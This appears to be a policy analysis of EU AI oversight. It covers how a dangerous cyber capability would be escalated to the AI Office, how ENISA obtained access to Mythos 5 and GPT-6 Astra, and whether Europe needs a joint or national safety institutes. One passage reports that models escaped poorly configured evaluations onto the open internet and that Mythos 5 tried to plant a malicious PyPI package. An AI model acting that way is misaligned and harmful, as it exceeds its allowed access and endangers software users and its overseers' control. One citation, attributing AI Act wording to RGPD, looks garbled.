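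1. **Check the result.** LNE repeats the test and rules out faults in the simulation. The team saves its logs, because the developer and the AI Office will both want to see them.
2. **Warn those who can respond at once.** ANSSI tells French hospitals how to protect themselves. INESIA's leaders tell the developer, which can block the instructions within days. Neither step depends on the AI Act.
3. **Tell the AI Office.** Anyone can write to it, but INESIA has no right to a reply. France can also raise the matter on the AI Board.
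4. **Seek a formal alert.** The scientific panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", in the wording that RGPD's *Article 90* reproduces. A French market surveillance authority could also file a request about the developer's chatbot, though not about the model alone.
5. **Get access.** The AI Office can ask for the developer's own test results and discuss them with the company. If it needs to see more, the Commission orders access and sets a deadline. It can send its own staff or appoint outside experts, possibly including LNE.
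6. **Act.** The Commission can make the developer strengthen the safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. Before imposing a fine, it must give the company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

The Commission can move faster in an emergency. The July regulation allows it to keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but only if there is already initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. A dangerous ability is not in itself a breach, so if the developer assessed the risk and took reasonable steps to reduce it, the Commission would have to use the slower route.

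That route could take months. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to respond to an alert from the panel, and it allows four months for answering a national authority. Open models recently took about that long to match closed ones on cyber tasks, so criminals might be able to download a model with the same ability before the AI Office decides whether to investigate. ANSSI's warning in the second step is therefore the hospitals' best protection, which is a good reason to keep skilled testers close to a national cybersecurity agency.

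### How ENISA came to test Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing two of the strongest American models. The Commission had obtained access to both by agreement.

Anthropic announced Mythos in April and offered it first to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. In early May the company declined to attend a European Parliament hearing on the model, citing short notice. Sioli told the hearing that talks with Anthropic had not yet led to access. That month, 30 members of the parliament from six political groups called on the Commission to get ENISA access to the model. OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the Commission access to its own new model.

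Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Three days later, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing.

The handover still took more than three months. The EU first had to arrange a secure way to use the model, and the two sides negotiated for months over what access would include. The American block on Mythos 5 in June added to the delay. When officials lifted it on 30 June, the model became available again only to approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

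On 10 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. OpenAI had been much quicker, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. But ENISA already had access to an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*), so they had probably settled the security arrangements before Astra came out.

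Neither case appears to have involved pre-deployment access. OpenAI's customers could use Astra from 3 September, and approved organisations had been using Mythos 5 since June. On 1 September, Anthropic had released a stronger version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

Press reports gave the wrong legal basis for ENISA's tests of Mythos. The Next Web and BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) both linked the tests to Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 92 lets the Commission, not ENISA, demand access, and there is no public sign that the Commission has used this power. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) quotes Regnier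 crediting "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. About 200 organisations, including NATO, had access under the same programme, so ENISA seems to have got the model as a trusted partner.

The prospect of legal powers may still have helped. Regnier had warned in May that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once enforcement began in August. ENISA had the model less than six weeks after enforcement began. But Anthropic made its offer two months before the Commission could compel it to give access. The Commission has not said whether the offer or the prospect of legal powers mattered more.

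The legal basis also affects what ENISA can learn. Anthropic allowed the agency to use Mythos 5 only for defensive purposes. The Next Web noted that neither side had explained how the tested version was configured, and the configuration can change the results. The Commission could have used an order under Article 92 to specify the version, ask for the weights and set a deadline.

ENISA does not appear to have published any results. If it finds a serious fault, it will need the AI Office to act, and the Commission has not explained how the two will work together. ENISA also has to contain the models it tests. The day before Regnier's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured evaluations, and that Mythos 5 had tried to plant a malicious package in PyPI, a public library of Python software. The Commission is building a secure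 testing platform with its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, and expects it to be ready by the end of 2026.

The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) argued in June that Europe did not need a new law to deal with models like Mythos, because the AI Act already mostly covered them. The ENISA case supports that view, since the Commission had a suitable power from August and apparently did not use it. An order might have soured relations with a company whose next model the EU will also want. But developers will learn from the first cases how long they can negotiate, and if the office never uses its powers, threatening to use them will become less effective.

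### Links with institutes outside the EU

The AI Office's main link with foreign institutes is the Network, where it represents the EU. It also signed an administrative arrangement on AI safety with Singapore's institute in November 2024. Earlier that year, the EU and the United States had announced a dialogue between the AI Office and the American institute, but it is unclear how much of it has continued since the American institute changed its name and purpose. In June 2026, Regnier said the Commission was intensifying discussions about powerful models with partners including the United States, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

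These links are better suited to sharing methods than findings. The AI Act protects the business secrets that the Commission obtains from developers. Article 78 allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to keep it secret, but most AI safety institutes are not regulators. If the AI Office found a serious fault in an American model, it could publish a general warning but might not be free to send the details to Britain or Australia. INESIA could share results from its own tests more freely, subject to French secrecy rules and any agreement with the developer.

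### One European institute or several national ones

One argument for a single joint institute is that qualified staff are scarce. If five European countries each had a ten-person team and each built its own large cyber simulation, they would use about 1,100 of their combined 2,200 weeks of staff time a year on much the same job. A joint team of 50 could build one simulation with 220 weeks of staff time, leaving 1,980 for other work.

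A single institute would also bargain better. The Commission took months to agree terms with Anthropic for one agency. Few companies would want to repeat that with 27 governments, and those that did could start with the friendliest. When OpenAI offered the Commission its model in May, it was also starting to contact member states one by one. If each country had to negotiate alone, small ones would probably wait longest for access. The Commission holds the power to compel a developer anyway.

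Defenders of national institutes can point out that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. ANSSI knows which French systems are weak and how foreign intelligence services attack them, and it will not share all of that at the European level. Testing whether AI models can help someone make biological weapons raises the same problem. The EU also has 24 official languages, and safeguards need testing in each.

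Political independence is another reason for Europe to have more than one evaluator. The Commission negotiates trade with the United States, which increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade issue, and it has already agreed to cut back parts of the AI Act. If the Commission were lenient with an American model to protect a trade deal, a team inside it would find it hard to object in public. INESIA or the institute Germany plans to create could publish a contrary result. National governments also favour certain companies, though, and a French institute would probably be less frank about Mistral than about OpenAI.

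At EU level, the AI Office, ENISA and the Joint Research Centre each do part of the work of an AI safety institute. It makes sense to test closed frontier models jointly and leave most other testing to the member states. National specialists could spend a year or two on the Joint Research Centre's platform, where they would share one secure laboratory and one agreement with each developer. The AI Office can already borrow experts from national authorities when it investigates AI systems, if those authorities agree. INESIA is not such an authority, so France would have to designate one of INESIA's members as one or send experts under a separate agreement.

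INESIA would then keep the work it can do without permission from the Commission or AI developers in California, such as testing open models in French, helping regulators and preparing French hospitals for attacks. It should also keep the right to publish. A joint laboratory would save a lot of money, but if only the Commission could release its results, national institutes could no longer offer a second opinion.
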